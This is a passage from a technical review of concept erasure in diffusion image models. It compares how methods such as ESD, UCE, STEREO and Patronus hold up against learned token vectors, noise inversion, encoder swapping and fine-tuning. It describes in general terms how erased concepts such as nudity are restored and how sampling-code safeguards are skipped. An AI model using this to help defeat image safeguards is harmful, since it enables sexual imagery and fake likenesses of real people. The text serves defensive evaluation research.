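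AEGIS trains the denoiser to give a target output for adversarial versions of the concept's prompt. To protect other concepts, it removes some or all of the part of an update that would push the weights further from their original values. It needs no set of harmless prompts, so the denoiser cannot relearn the concept from them.

For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8.45% of the time against AEGIS, which had an FID of 17.43. It had succeeded 21.13% of the time against the AdvUnlearn encoder, which had an FID of 19.34. The comparison is reasonably fair because the two sets of results give the same FID for the original model and the same results for ESD. Most of the gain came from the learned target, since attack success rose to 52.11% without it.

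P4D, the prompt search that also uses the original model, did better, succeeding 12.06% of the time for nudity, 36% for Van Gogh's style and 28% for churches. The three attacks in Li and colleagues' main comparison all supply text, so these results concern only the first quantity in the inequality.

The paper also proves a lower bound on how far erasure moves the denoiser's prediction. Let $\Delta$ be the squared distance between the original prediction for the concept's name and the target, and let $\delta$ be the squared error that remains after training. If $\delta<\Delta$ at a given step, the triangle inequality gives

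$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,z_e)-\epsilon_0(x_t,z_e)\right\|_2^2\ \ge\ \left(\sqrt{\Delta}-\sqrt{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Successful training must therefore change what the denoiser predicts for the name. The bound holds only for the conditioning $z_e$.

### Robustness and damage

SalUn, which uses no adversarial training, has one of the lowest success rates for attacks that use learned token vectors. In *TINA*'s tests, such an attack brought nudity back only 2.82% of the time after SalUn had erased it, but the same attack succeeded 58% of the time when the erased concept was tench.

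Loss of picture quality may explain the contrast. The nudity version of SalUn has the high FID noted earlier (33.62), although Ahn and Jung measured a smaller loss. When Li and colleagues tested SalUn on erasing churches, the FID stayed at 17.38 and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 62% of the time. So SalUn resisted attacks in the version that lost a lot of quality but, judging by churches, not in the object versions. This explanation remains an inference because nobody has measured both quality and learned-vector attacks on the same SalUn object model.

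Scissorhands, another method that retrains selected weights, fits the same pattern. None of *TINA*'s attempts to recover tench from it with a learned vector succeeded. In Li and colleagues' tests on churches, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it only 6% of the time, but the erased model's FID was 68.02.

To show an extreme case, Yin and colleagues removed the part of S-GRACE's loss that protects unrelated concepts. Attack success fell to zero, but the FID rose from 15.01 to 87.27. They note that a model that can't make coherent pictures is trivially robust. A low attack success rate should therefore be reported with a measure of the same model's image quality.

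STEREO does better on this measure. With nudity erased, its FID was 18.27 in Li and colleagues' tests, compared with 16.70 for the original model, and 15.70 in Yin and colleagues' tests, compared with 14.05. Its pictures matched their prompts less well than the original's, with a CLIP score of 0.286 against 0.311, slightly below even SalUn's 0.287. STEREO is the best evidence so far that a denoiser can resist learned token vectors for several kinds of concept without severe damage.

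### Erasure that doesn't depend on the input

All the methods so far start from a list or range of inputs. Pham and colleagues tried to avoid this in their 2024 work on task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They first fine-tune the denoiser to draw the concept with an empty caption, so that the change isn't tied to any wording. They then subtract that change from the original weights:

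$$\Delta=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta=\theta_0-\alpha\,\Delta.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

They also defined what erasure must achieve. A *conditional* standard limits the chance of the concept appearing over a given set of prompts, and most existing methods aim for this. Their *unconditional* standard measures how complex an input must be to bring the concept back with more than a chosen probability. The score is the complexity of the simplest input that succeeds, whether or not anyone would think to type it.

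Nobody can calculate this score for a full-sized model, so the researchers built a small one that draws handwritten digits from a conditioning input of only eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 by ordinary fine-tuning on the input for 0 and, separately, by subtracting a task vector.

| Model | Draws a 0 when given the input for 0 | Draws other digits correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% |
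| Fine-tuned | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Task vector | 0.4% | 97.3% |

Fine-tuning and the task vector look equally good by the usual tests. Pham and colleagues then tried every point on a grid of possible conditioning inputs. With five values for each of the eight numbers in the input, or 390,625 combinations, they found inputs that made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability. The task vector kept that probability much lower at every grid size they tried.

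This comes close to measuring $\sup_z h_\theta(z)$ directly, and it shows that a model can meet the usual standard but fail the stricter one. An exhaustive search is impossible because Stable Diffusion's conditioning has 59,136 numbers. Even if each could take only two values, the number of combinations would have 17,802 digits.

The results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are harder to interpret. The task vector did worse than ESD on ordinary requests but far better against the attack. Over the same ten objects as in 2023, the model edited with the task vector drew the erased object 10.8% of the time when asked by name, compared with 0.2% for ESD. When the attack used a learned token vector, the rates were 0.2% for the task vector and 60.1% for ESD.

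But an attacker could achieve more than the 0.2%. For churches, the plain name worked 12.4% of the time and the learned vector 0.4%. The name is a single word with its own token vector, which the search could have chosen. The search missed an input known to work, so it may have missed better ones too. The result does show that a standard search no longer finds the concept easily.

Resisting attacks also takes a much larger $\alpha$ than suppressing the concept's name does, and a large $\alpha$ harms unrelated concepts. Pham and colleagues chose the strength by collecting 100 different token vectors that made the original model draw the concept, then looking for an $\alpha$ at which none of them worked well. When they used fewer than five vectors, a weak edit looked safe, but Concept Inversion still recovered the concept. Leaving some layers of the denoiser unedited reduced the harm to unrelated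 concepts, although the best choice of layers depended on the concept being erased. So although the edit itself doesn't use a list of inputs, choosing its strength does, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out future attacks.

### Changing both networks

A developer can also combine a robust encoder with an edited denoiser, as Lee and colleagues did on FLUX with their HiRM encoder. With $\tau'$ for the robust encoder, the three attackers now face

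$$\max_p h_\theta(\tau'(p)),\qquad \max_p h_\theta(\tau(p)),\qquad \sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}h_\theta(z).$$

In the first expression the attacker supplies text to the released model, in the second they put the original encoder back, and in the third they choose the conditioning. Only the first expression includes the robust encoder.

Testing the combined model through text can therefore miss a weak denoiser. The lowest rate on FLUX, 3.16%, could come from a strong encoder with a weak denoiser or from two moderately strong parts, and these would behave very differently once the encoder is swapped. Developers who publish the weights should also report how the edited denoiser performs with the original encoder, as Lee and colleagues did.

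Edits to the encoder and the denoiser may also interact. Developers usually train a robust encoder against the original denoiser, and an edited denoiser may generate the concept from different conditioning. AdvUnlearn gave DreamShaper and Protogen less protection, which shows that such a mismatch can matter. Lee and colleagues' results on FLUX are encouraging because their encoder helped with denoisers edited in two different ways.

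### Newer denoisers

All the figures for learned token vectors in this section come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use rectified-flow transformers, which learn the direction from noise to picture along a nearly straight path instead of predicting the noise to remove. The distinction between necessary and sufficient doesn't depend on which method a model uses.

The factorisation of UCE applies only partly to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It works in Stable Diffusion 1.4 because every cross-attention layer receives the same conditioning, but in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, text and picture vectors update each other from layer to layer. A matrix $A$ applied where the text vectors enter would still act as a filter on them. An edit in a later layer would act on a mixture of text and picture, so it wouldn't reduce to one filter on the original conditioning. That doesn't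 make the edit more robust, but it means we can't determine its robustness from the algebra alone.

There is also less evidence from attacks, since Lee and colleagues tested FLUX with text rather than learned vectors. The rates for learned vectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are a poor guide to FLUX, since results can change a good deal even between similar models. When Li and colleagues moved AEGIS from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity rose from 8.45% to 26.76%.

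## Starting noise and images as further ways in

A denoiser that rarely draws the concept from any conditioning can still draw it for someone who chooses the other inputs. The rate $h_\theta(z)$ is an average over random starting noise, so a low rate only means that few starting noises lead to the concept. Write $G_\theta(z,x_T)$ for the picture that a model with denoiser weights $\theta$ makes from conditioning $z$ and starting noise $x_T$, using a sampler that adds no further randomness. Then

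$$h_\theta(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x_T}\left[\phi_c\big(G_\theta(z,x_T)\big)\right]\ \le\ \sup_{x_T}\phi_c\big(G_\theta(z,x_T)\big).$$

In the one-number example, the retrained denoiser draws the concept at 8 with probability 0.02, or for one starting noise in fifty. Anyone who finds such a noise can reuse it to get the concept every time.

The person running the model can also start from a partly noised picture, as Whitaker did with his macaw, or use a separate network to steer the picture at each step. All of these methods work with an empty prompt, so a robust text encoder has almost nothing to act on.

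### Steering away or forgetting

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an edit to the denoiser could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but could still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to generate the concept even without a prompt.

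Bayes' rule shows why this matters. For a partly denoised picture $x_t$ and a concept $c$,

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t).$$

The denoiser estimates the first term on the right when the prompt is empty. The second term pushes the image towards the concept and normally comes from the prompt. An edit that disrupts only the second term leaves the first unchanged, so an external classifier could supply the push instead. An edit that lowers $p(x_t)$ around pictures of the concept would be harder to bypass.

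Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three artists' styles to find out which kind of erasure each method performs. Two of the methods are new to this report. Gradient ascent trains the denoiser directly to make pictures of the concept less likely, and RECE repeatedly finds and removes embeddings that bring the concept back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column covers unrelated concepts, so higher is better there.

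| Method | Learned token vector | Finishing a picture after 5 of 50 steps | After 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
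| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

In the two middle columns, the original model begins a picture of the concept and the erased model finishes it. After five steps the picture is still mostly noise, yet UCE turned it into the concept 42.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the original model. STEREO resisted at five steps but less well at ten. Gradient ascent and the task vector resisted at both five and ten steps, so starting from a partly made picture doesn't guarantee that an erased model will produce the concept.

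The extra-noise probe adds randomness at every step, so the image can depart from the trajectory set by the edit. Lu and colleagues ran it several times and kept the image that best matched the concept, so these rates are higher than a single run would give. They also sketch a proof that a concept which has left some trace in the model will reappear with positive probability. This guarantee is weak because that probability can be far too small to matter.

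Another probe hides the middle of a picture of the concept and has the model fill it in. For every method, a classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, but most of each result was the supplied picture. The CLIP score for the filled-in part alone, which is more informative, was 29.5 for the original model, 25.9 for the task vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u did better here than gradient ascent, although it did worse on every probe in the table, so the division into two kinds of erasure is only approximate.

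In the final version of the study, Lu and colleagues add an outside classifier, a small network trained to recognise the concept in partly noised pictures, and use it to steer the denoiser. They report that this revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other probes. However, the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so some of those traces may come from it rather than the image model.

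Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from the concept without removing it. The table supports this for UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD. The three more robust methods did more damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO scored 52.8% on these, almost as low as gradient ascent, which is a larger loss than its FID after erasing nudity had suggested.

### Starting from a picture's own noise

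Image editors often run the denoising process backwards, from a finished picture to starting noise that would produce it. This is called inversion, and *M-ErasureBench* uses it to test models that have had a concept erased. The benchmark covers ten everyday concepts, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and takes its reference pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the prompt named the concept, an object detector found it in 96.1% of that model's pictures. Receler, the third method below, trains small additions to the denoiser against adversarial prompts.

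| What the attacker supplies | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Token vector learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Token vector learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

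Receler's adversarial training helped against text attacks and partly against learned token vectors, but hardly at all against inverted noise. The noise attack worked best with an empty prompt. It worked less well on the erased models when the prompt named the concept, but the concept still appeared more than half the time if the noise came from the erased model itself.

The row for noise inverted with the original model is the most informative about the edits. That noise reproduces the reference picture only if the erased model follows nearly the same path as the original. UCE did so 95.2% of the time. This fits the earlier result that UCE amounts to a filter on the conditioning, since a filter aimed at the concept's name probably changes little when the prompt is empty. ESD's lower rate suggests that its edit also changed what the denoiser does without a prompt.

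*M-ErasureBench* also proposes a remedy, IRECE. At one step of generation, IRECE uses the cross-attention layers to find the parts of the picture that respond to the concept's name and replaces them with fresh noise. The erased model then continues from there. In the hardest test, with noise inverted on the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. The rest of each picture stayed much the same.

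That reduction is useful to whoever controls the software. But IRECE is an extra step in the sampling code and doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a downloaded model can skip it, just as they can skip the safety filter.

### Recall or reconstruction

*TINA* (March 2026) extends this kind of test to the strongest defences. Without any text, its method recovered nudity in 78.87% of cases for AdvUnlearn, 71.13% for SalUn and 80.99% for STEREO, and Van Gogh's style in 44% of cases for STEREO. It also recovered a tench in 78% of cases for Scissorhands, from which no learned token vector had recovered one. The paper infers that erasure methods "merely obscure" concepts and that the visual knowledge persists.

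This is true of AdvUnlearn, but no test was needed to show it, because AdvUnlearn keeps the original denoiser. The figure is more useful as a baseline. STEREO retrained the denoiser against strong attacks and still scored about the same on nudity as AdvUnlearn's unedited denoiser. Either STEREO removed nothing, or the test measures something other than knowledge of the concept.

There is good reason to doubt the test, because the attacker supplied a picture of the concept and the method searched for noise that would reproduce it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the compressed picture and the starting noise each consist of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, or 16,384 in all. The noise can therefore encode the whole picture, and the model may only be recovering what the attacker supplied.

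A mathematical argument makes this sharper. With many small steps, a sampler that adds no randomness approximately follows a differential equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f_\theta(x,t),$$

where $f_\theta$ comes from the denoiser's noise prediction. If $f_\theta$ is smooth enough, exactly one path passes through each point, and the path can be followed in either direction. Every compressed picture then has a starting noise that leads to it, whatever the weights $\theta$ are and whatever the model learned. So $\sup_{x_T}\phi_c(G_\theta(z,x_T))$ is close to 1 for every denoiser, including one that has never seen the concept. No developer could pass a test that requires every possible starting noise to be safe. Real samplers take a limited number of steps, so the argument holds only approximately for them.

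*TINA+*, an extended version of *TINA* published in August 2026, confirms the problem by experiment. It applies the March method to an untrained denoiser with random weights. The method still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. *TINA+* rules out paths on which the partly noised picture becomes much fainter than it should be at that noise level, and this correction reduced both rates to zero.

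| Denoiser | Van Gogh, March method | Van Gogh, August method |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60% | 0% |
| Original weights (AdvUnlearn) | 70% | 68% |
| ESD | 70% | 60% |
| STEREO | 44% | 46% |

The March method did better on random weights than on STEREO, so its 44% is no evidence that STEREO retains Van Gogh's style. The August figures are better evidence, because the corrected method separates trained denoisers from an untrained one. For nudity, it gave 92.37% for AdvUnlearn, 73.73% for SalUn and 97.46% for STEREO. These percentages are consistent with a set of 118 pictures, and the March percentages with a set of 142, so the rise since March may come from the choice of pictures.

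*TINA* also uses the denoiser's activations as evidence. The recovered noises for four objects looked alike, but the activations they produced fell into four clear clusters. In the August account, though, each object's noises went into a different model, the one from which ESD had erased that object, so the clusters could reflect differences between the models as much as differences between the objects.

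### The control that is missing

A denoiser with random weights is a weak control because it can't draw anything. A trained denoiser has learned about edges, skin, brushwork and faces in general, which might be enough to reproduce a supplied painting by an artist whose work wasn't in its training data.

The same test should also be run on a control model, trained the same way but without examples of the concept. The test would detect knowledge left behind by erasure only if the control reproduced the supplied pictures much less often than an erased model, and the difference would measure that knowledge. Training a second Stable Diffusion as the control would be expensive, but a small model would do for a first attempt. Apparently nobody has published the test with a control of either size.

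The tests by Pham and colleagues, described earlier, came closest. Learned token vectors worked much worse for concepts missing from the training data, including a digit left out when training one of their two small MNIST models. If the vectors had worked equally well for those concepts, even filtering the training data would have offered no protection.

This finding supports conclusions drawn from learned token vectors, but it applies poorly to starting noise. A token vector has 768 numbers and has to work with many different starting noises, so it can't store a particular picture in detail. The starting noise has more than twenty times as many numbers and has to produce only one picture, so it might store that picture in detail. The two-model experiment would still work well for starting noise. One could give the model that never saw the missing digit a picture of that digit and check whether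 inversion reproduces it.

A different way to separate recall from reconstruction is to ask how ordinary the recovered noise is. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, did this for nine erasure methods and six concepts, this time giving the model each picture's caption as well. For every recovered noise they calculated the negative log-likelihood under the normal distribution from which models draw their starting noise. They then compared pictures of the erased concept, $E$, with ordinary photographs, $R$:

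$$d(E,R)=\frac{\text{distance from the scores of } E \text{ to those of random noise}}{\text{distance from the scores of } R \text{ to those of random noise}}.$$

A value near 1 means that the model treats the two groups alike, while successful erasure should give a high value. The highest value was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes, and even then the scores of the two groups overlapped. Many of the tested methods, which included AdvUnlearn, scored about the same as the original model. Each picture tested could also be produced from at least ten clearly different starting noises, so blocking one noise would not block the picture.

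This is stronger evidence than reconstruction alone, but the score has limits. An array of zeros has the best possible likelihood and produces a poor picture. The likelihood of the noise also isn't the likelihood of the picture, which depends on how much the denoiser stretches or squeezes the space around it:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0)=\log\mathcal N(x_T;0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_0}\right|.$$

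The score covers only the first term on the right.

A test with a scrambled picture shows what inversion can reproduce and why the score is useful. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model from which churches had been erased. The model reproduced the scrambled picture well enough that, after the squares were put back in order, the copy's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's. A training set is unlikely to contain such a picture, so inversion can reproduce pictures unlike anything the model has learned. But the copy was poor, and the noise that inversion recovered was unusual. Random noise of this size scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The noise for the intact church scored 23,050, while the noise for the scrambled one scored 23,890, about seven standard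 deviations above the average for random noise.

The erased model therefore still treated a church as an ordinary picture, but not the jumble. That suggests some knowledge survived, though perhaps only of buildings, since a model trained without churches might also give an intact church a normal score.

### Copying a picture and making a new one

What an attacker can do with the knowledge matters more for safety than whether it persists. Someone who supplies a picture and gets the same picture back has gained nothing. Erasure is meant to stop people from making new material: sexual images, invented scenes of a real person, or more paintings in a living artist's style.

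Of the tests in this section, inversion measures copying, while the extra-noise probe and learned token vectors produce new pictures. Finishing a half-made picture leaves more to the erased model than inversion does, but the attacker needs the original model to start the picture, and that model could simply draw the concept. In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO let the concept through 1.1% of the time with the extra-noise probe and 6.3% with learned token vectors, so its 97.46% for inverted noise greatly overstates what an attacker could do with it. ESD-x and UCE did badly on both kinds of test.

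Copying a picture could still lead to new ones if the recovered noise also produced variations, for example when the attacker uses a different prompt or slightly changes the noise. A fair test would count how many clearly different pictures of the concept an attacker gets from each picture they supply.

Someone could also supply a picture that doesn't show the concept, such as an ordinary photograph of a real person, and have the model add nudity. The reconstruction objection doesn't apply there, because the nudity has to come from the model. But in every test described here that supplied a picture, finished or half-made, the picture already contained the concept.

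## Which attackers robust erasure can stop

How someone can attack a model depends on their access to it. A person using it through a website can usually send only text, while someone who has downloaded its files can change any input, retrain the network, or use another model instead. A defence can therefore stop one of these attackers but not the other.

### What the attacker controls

The table lists attackers from least to most control. "Measured" means published experiments support the entry, and "argued" means it follows from how the models work.

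| What the attacker controls | Robust text encoder | Erasure in the denoiser | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts to a hosted model | Strong (measured) | Strong for the better methods (measured) | Prompt and output filters (argued) |
| Prompts optimised elsewhere and sent to a hosted model | Strong to moderate (measured) | Varies widely by method (measured) | Prompt filters (measured), output filters (argued) |
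| Token vectors | Weak (measured) | Strong for a few methods (measured) | Output filters, if a service runs them (argued) |
| Conditioning | None (argued) | Some (measured only on a small digit model) | Output filters, if a service runs them (argued) |
| Starting noise and sampling | Almost none (measured) | Some, against making new pictures (measured) | Output filters, if a service runs them (argued) |
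| The weights | None (argued) | Little for ESD and UCE (measured) | Training that resists fine-tuning raises the cost (measured) |
| A different, unerased model | None (argued) | None (argued) | None in the released model (argued) |

How well a robust encoder resists optimised prompts depends on what the attacker optimised them against. In the earlier tests, ready-made attack prompts rarely succeeded, while prompts optimised on a copy of the defended model did much better. An attacker without a copy can still refine prompts using the pictures that the service returns. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) report that such a search recovered nudity for 97.8% of prompts on average across five erasure methods, but none of the five retrains the text encoder, and the safety filters were off.

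Anyone who has downloaded a model controls its token vectors, conditioning, starting noise and weights, and can attack through whichever works best. A downloaded model is therefore only as safe as the least protected of the four.

### Where researchers draw the line

Pham and colleagues give their attacker the erased model's weights, knowledge of the erasure method, example pictures of the concept and "moderately significant computational power", but forbid any change to the weights. This ban works better as an experimental control than as a description of a real attacker, who could use the same resources to fine-tune the model. Pham and colleagues wanted to find out whether the ability to draw the concept survives erasure, and if the model still draws it with the weights fixed, that is evidence that it does.

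Farashah and colleagues draw a narrower line, since TEA's definition of risk covers only prompts.

*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering the person with a downloaded model. The method trains the denoiser on partly denoised pictures that the denoiser itself produces. At each step, its response to an unsafe prompt has to match the original model's response to a safe one. The paper assumes an attacker who runs the model on their own system and can leave out any filter or added guidance, but who supplies only text. It excludes retraining because "erased or filtered concepts can in principle be reintroduced" that way.

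Zheng and colleagues reject external filters because a user can remove them after release. They class AdvUnlearn with the methods that edit the model itself, which they consider more durable. This distinction is hard to defend for encoder-only methods because, as noted earlier for Buster, the encoder is as easy to replace as a filter. Zheng and colleagues' own method changes the generator, so it doesn't have this problem.

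TRuST, another recent denoiser method, recalculates at each training step which cross-attention weights matter most for the concept and changes only those. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) test it against two attackers who both use prompts: a static one who knows nothing about the model, and an adaptive one who knows its weights and how the developers edited it. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 1.18% of the time against TRuST and 21.1% against AdvUnlearn, and TRuST barely changed image quality. On this evidence, developers no longer have to edit the encoder instead of the denoiser to get strong resistance to text attacks.

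### Running the weights without changing them

On a personal computer, the files used to run a model can also be used to alter it, and *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points to a widely used fine-tuning interface in the public *diffusers* library. An attacker who can run the model but not alter it usually lacks the hardware or skill, or is using a system that someone else controls.

Hardware makes some difference. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor can make a picture in minutes, while fine-tuning typically takes up to an hour on a small graphics card. Someone with an old laptop might therefore run a model but struggle to retrain it. However, renting a graphics card is cheap, and the paper reports that tutorials and one-click web services have removed much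 of the need for skill.

A more convincing case is the attacker described earlier, who studies a leaked copy of a model that someone else hosts. Mansi and colleagues list ways to get such a copy, including a security breach, an insider and reverse engineering.

Neither case justifies a test in which the attacker can use a downloaded model's weights but must keep its encoder. An old laptop that can run the robust encoder can also run the original.

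### Recovery by fine-tuning

Pham and colleagues called fine-tuning a trivial way to undo erasure, and later work has measured how well it does so. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with UCE, then retrained the erased models in two ways. One reversed the ESD objective to push the denoiser towards the erased concept. The other taught the model a new word from a few example pictures. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object.

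| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | Reversed ESD objective | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Each timed run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. All the timed runs were for cassette players, which the classifier recognised in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures, so the times don't show how quickly a clearly recognisable concept returns.

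Retraining on example pictures is better evidence of what an outsider could do than retraining with the reversed objective. The notation for the reversed objective suggests that its training targets come from the original model, although the text isn't clear about this. If they do, the attacker already has an unerased copy and gains nothing by retraining. Example pictures require no such copy, but the results with them are uneven. For golf balls, which UCE had barely erased, retraining on pictures lowered recognition from 68.5% to 15%.

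Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure suppresses concepts without removing them. Recovering a concept by fine-tuning isn't enough to prove this, because fine-tuning also teaches models concepts they never knew. Creţu and colleagues showed this with a Pokémon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of their prompts produced the character. After they fine-tuned the denoiser and text encoder on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. To show that an erased concept is only suppressed, a researcher would have to show that the erased model relearns it faster than a comparable model that never had it.

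### Is denoiser erasure worth demanding?

These results support a serious objection to the demand that developers erase concepts from the denoiser. Anyone who can replace the conditioning has the model's files, and can usually also fine-tune the denoiser or download the original model. For an attacker who can do either, moving the defence from the encoder to the denoiser does little more than force a change of method. The Pokémon test strengthens the objection, because perfect erasure would leave a model equivalent to one never trained on the concept, and fine-tuning can teach such a model the concept.

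The second half of the objection is decisive for most published experiments, which use the public Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also extends to other developers' models, since an attacker only needs a model that draws the concept well enough. Zheng and colleagues cite a count of 40.6 million images from Civitai, a platform for open image models. The share flagged as unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Erasing nudity from one more open model therefore does little to reduce what people can make.

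However, a developer may release only the erased version of a new denoiser. An older model may be a poor substitute if the new one is much better, for instance at drawing a convincing likeness of a person.

For such a model, the place of the defence affects the cost of an attack. Creţu and colleagues propose a way to express this. A model is secure against a given attacker if

$$t_1+t_2\,Q\ \ge\ t_{\max},$$

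where $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and judge one picture, and $Q$ is the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $r$, a 95% chance requires the smallest $Q$ for which $1-(1-r)^Q\ge 0.95$. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, and they give 20 years as an example. They suggest that a defence for an open model should make $t_1$ comparable to the time needed to train from scratch. A defence for a hosted model should make $Q$ very large.

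If only the encoder is defended, $t_1$ is close to zero, because the attacker loads a public file and needs no pictures or training. Erasure in the denoiser raises $t_1$ to minutes or perhaps an hour, and the attacker must also collect examples and learn to use training software. Both times are tiny compared with 20 years. But many people who would load a different file wouldn't train a network, so even this small amount of extra work may stop casual misuse.

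How well denoiser erasure protects a model depends on whether attackers share their results. One person can fine-tune an erased model to restore what was erased and publish the new weights. The difficulty of fine-tuning then no longer deters others, because they only have to download those weights. Denoiser erasure protects more when an attacker needs something that others can't readily supply, such as pictures of a particular private person.

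Many people who run a downloaded model aren't trying to attack it and may want to avoid unsafe pictures. If their application loads the robust encoder by default, the encoder still protects them from generating such pictures by accident, as it does on a website.

### Making fine-tuning harder

Some researchers accept that attackers will retrain the model and design defenses to make that retraining fail. Patronus first retrains the image decoder so that unsafe output becomes a blank image, then changes the denoiser so that it handles unsafe images badly. It leaves the text encoder unchanged. To protect these changes, training repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy on unsafe pictures. It then adjusts the real weights so that the copy still performs poorly, while a separate loss preserves harmless pictures.

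Between 1% and 3% of the prompts in three attack sets succeeded against the protected denoiser, compared with 40% to 85% against Stable Diffusion 1.4. Picture quality hardly changed, with an FID of 23.6 compared with 23.4. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the protected denoiser on 200 unsafe pictures, its images still showed almost nothing that matched unsafe prompts. In the same test, ESD lost its protection after one or two steps.

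Li and colleagues call the safeguard in the image decoder "inseparable", but Stable Diffusion's decoder is a separate file, just like its text encoder, so an attacker could put the original decoder back. They tested this case by combining the protected denoiser with the original decoder and fine-tuning the denoiser on 3,000 unsafe pictures. Training made little progress with some methods. With others, the training loss came close to the original model's, but they argue that it stayed too high for the model to generate unsafe pictures.

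Patronus begins to fail when an attacker uses more than about 2,000 pictures and 500 training steps. Li and colleagues calculate that this is 10 times the data and 25 times the computation needed to break earlier defences, but the attack still needs few resources in absolute terms. Liu and Zhang's retraining from example pictures also ran for 500 steps and took about four minutes, although the time per step depends on the hardware and the number of pictures in each step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could discard the protected weights and train a new model.

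Meta-unlearning takes a related approach and can be added to existing erasure methods. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, also simulate fine-tuning during training, but they try to make the model damage itself when someone teaches it the concept. Let $L_c$ be the denoiser's loss on pictures of the concept, $L_r$ its loss on harmless pictures, and $s$ the size of a fine-tuning step. To first order, the extra term that they minimise is

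$$-L_c(\theta)+s\left\|\nabla L_c(\theta)\right\|^2+s\,\zeta\,\nabla L_c(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_r(\theta).$$

The first part keeps the loss on the concept high. The second makes the slope of that loss shallow, so each fine-tuning step reduces the loss less. The third, with strength $\zeta$, makes that slope oppose the slope of the loss on harmless pictures, so a step that improves pictures of the concept makes harmless pictures worse.

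The table shows how often a detector found nudity after fine-tuning. The versions labelled "Meta" include the extra term.

| Erasure method | Version | Before fine-tuning | 50 steps on unsafe pictures | 300 steps on unsafe pictures | 300 steps on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Ordinary | 6.34% | 23.24% | 53.52% | 14.79% |
| ESD | Meta | 0% | 4.23% | 38.03% | 4.23% |
| RECE | Ordinary | 4.93% | 11.27% | 22.54% | 7.75% |
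| RECE | Meta | 4.23% | 5.63% | 15.49% | 5.63% |

Meta-unlearning slows relearning but doesn't stop it. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, the longest run tested, the protected ESD model produced nudity about as often as the ordinary one had between 100 and 200 steps. The self-damage was also brief in a model erased with UCE, which could no longer draw a woman after one step but had partly regained the ability within twelve.

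As the last column shows, fine-tuning on harmless pictures more than doubled how often the ordinary ESD model produced nudity, so a user could weaken the erasure without meaning to. In the protected version, the rate stayed below 5%.

Resisting fine-tuning also doesn't make a model resistant to prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 62.68% of the time against the protected RECE model, only slightly less than the 64.79% without the extra term. Someone with the weights would do better to search for prompts than to retrain this model.

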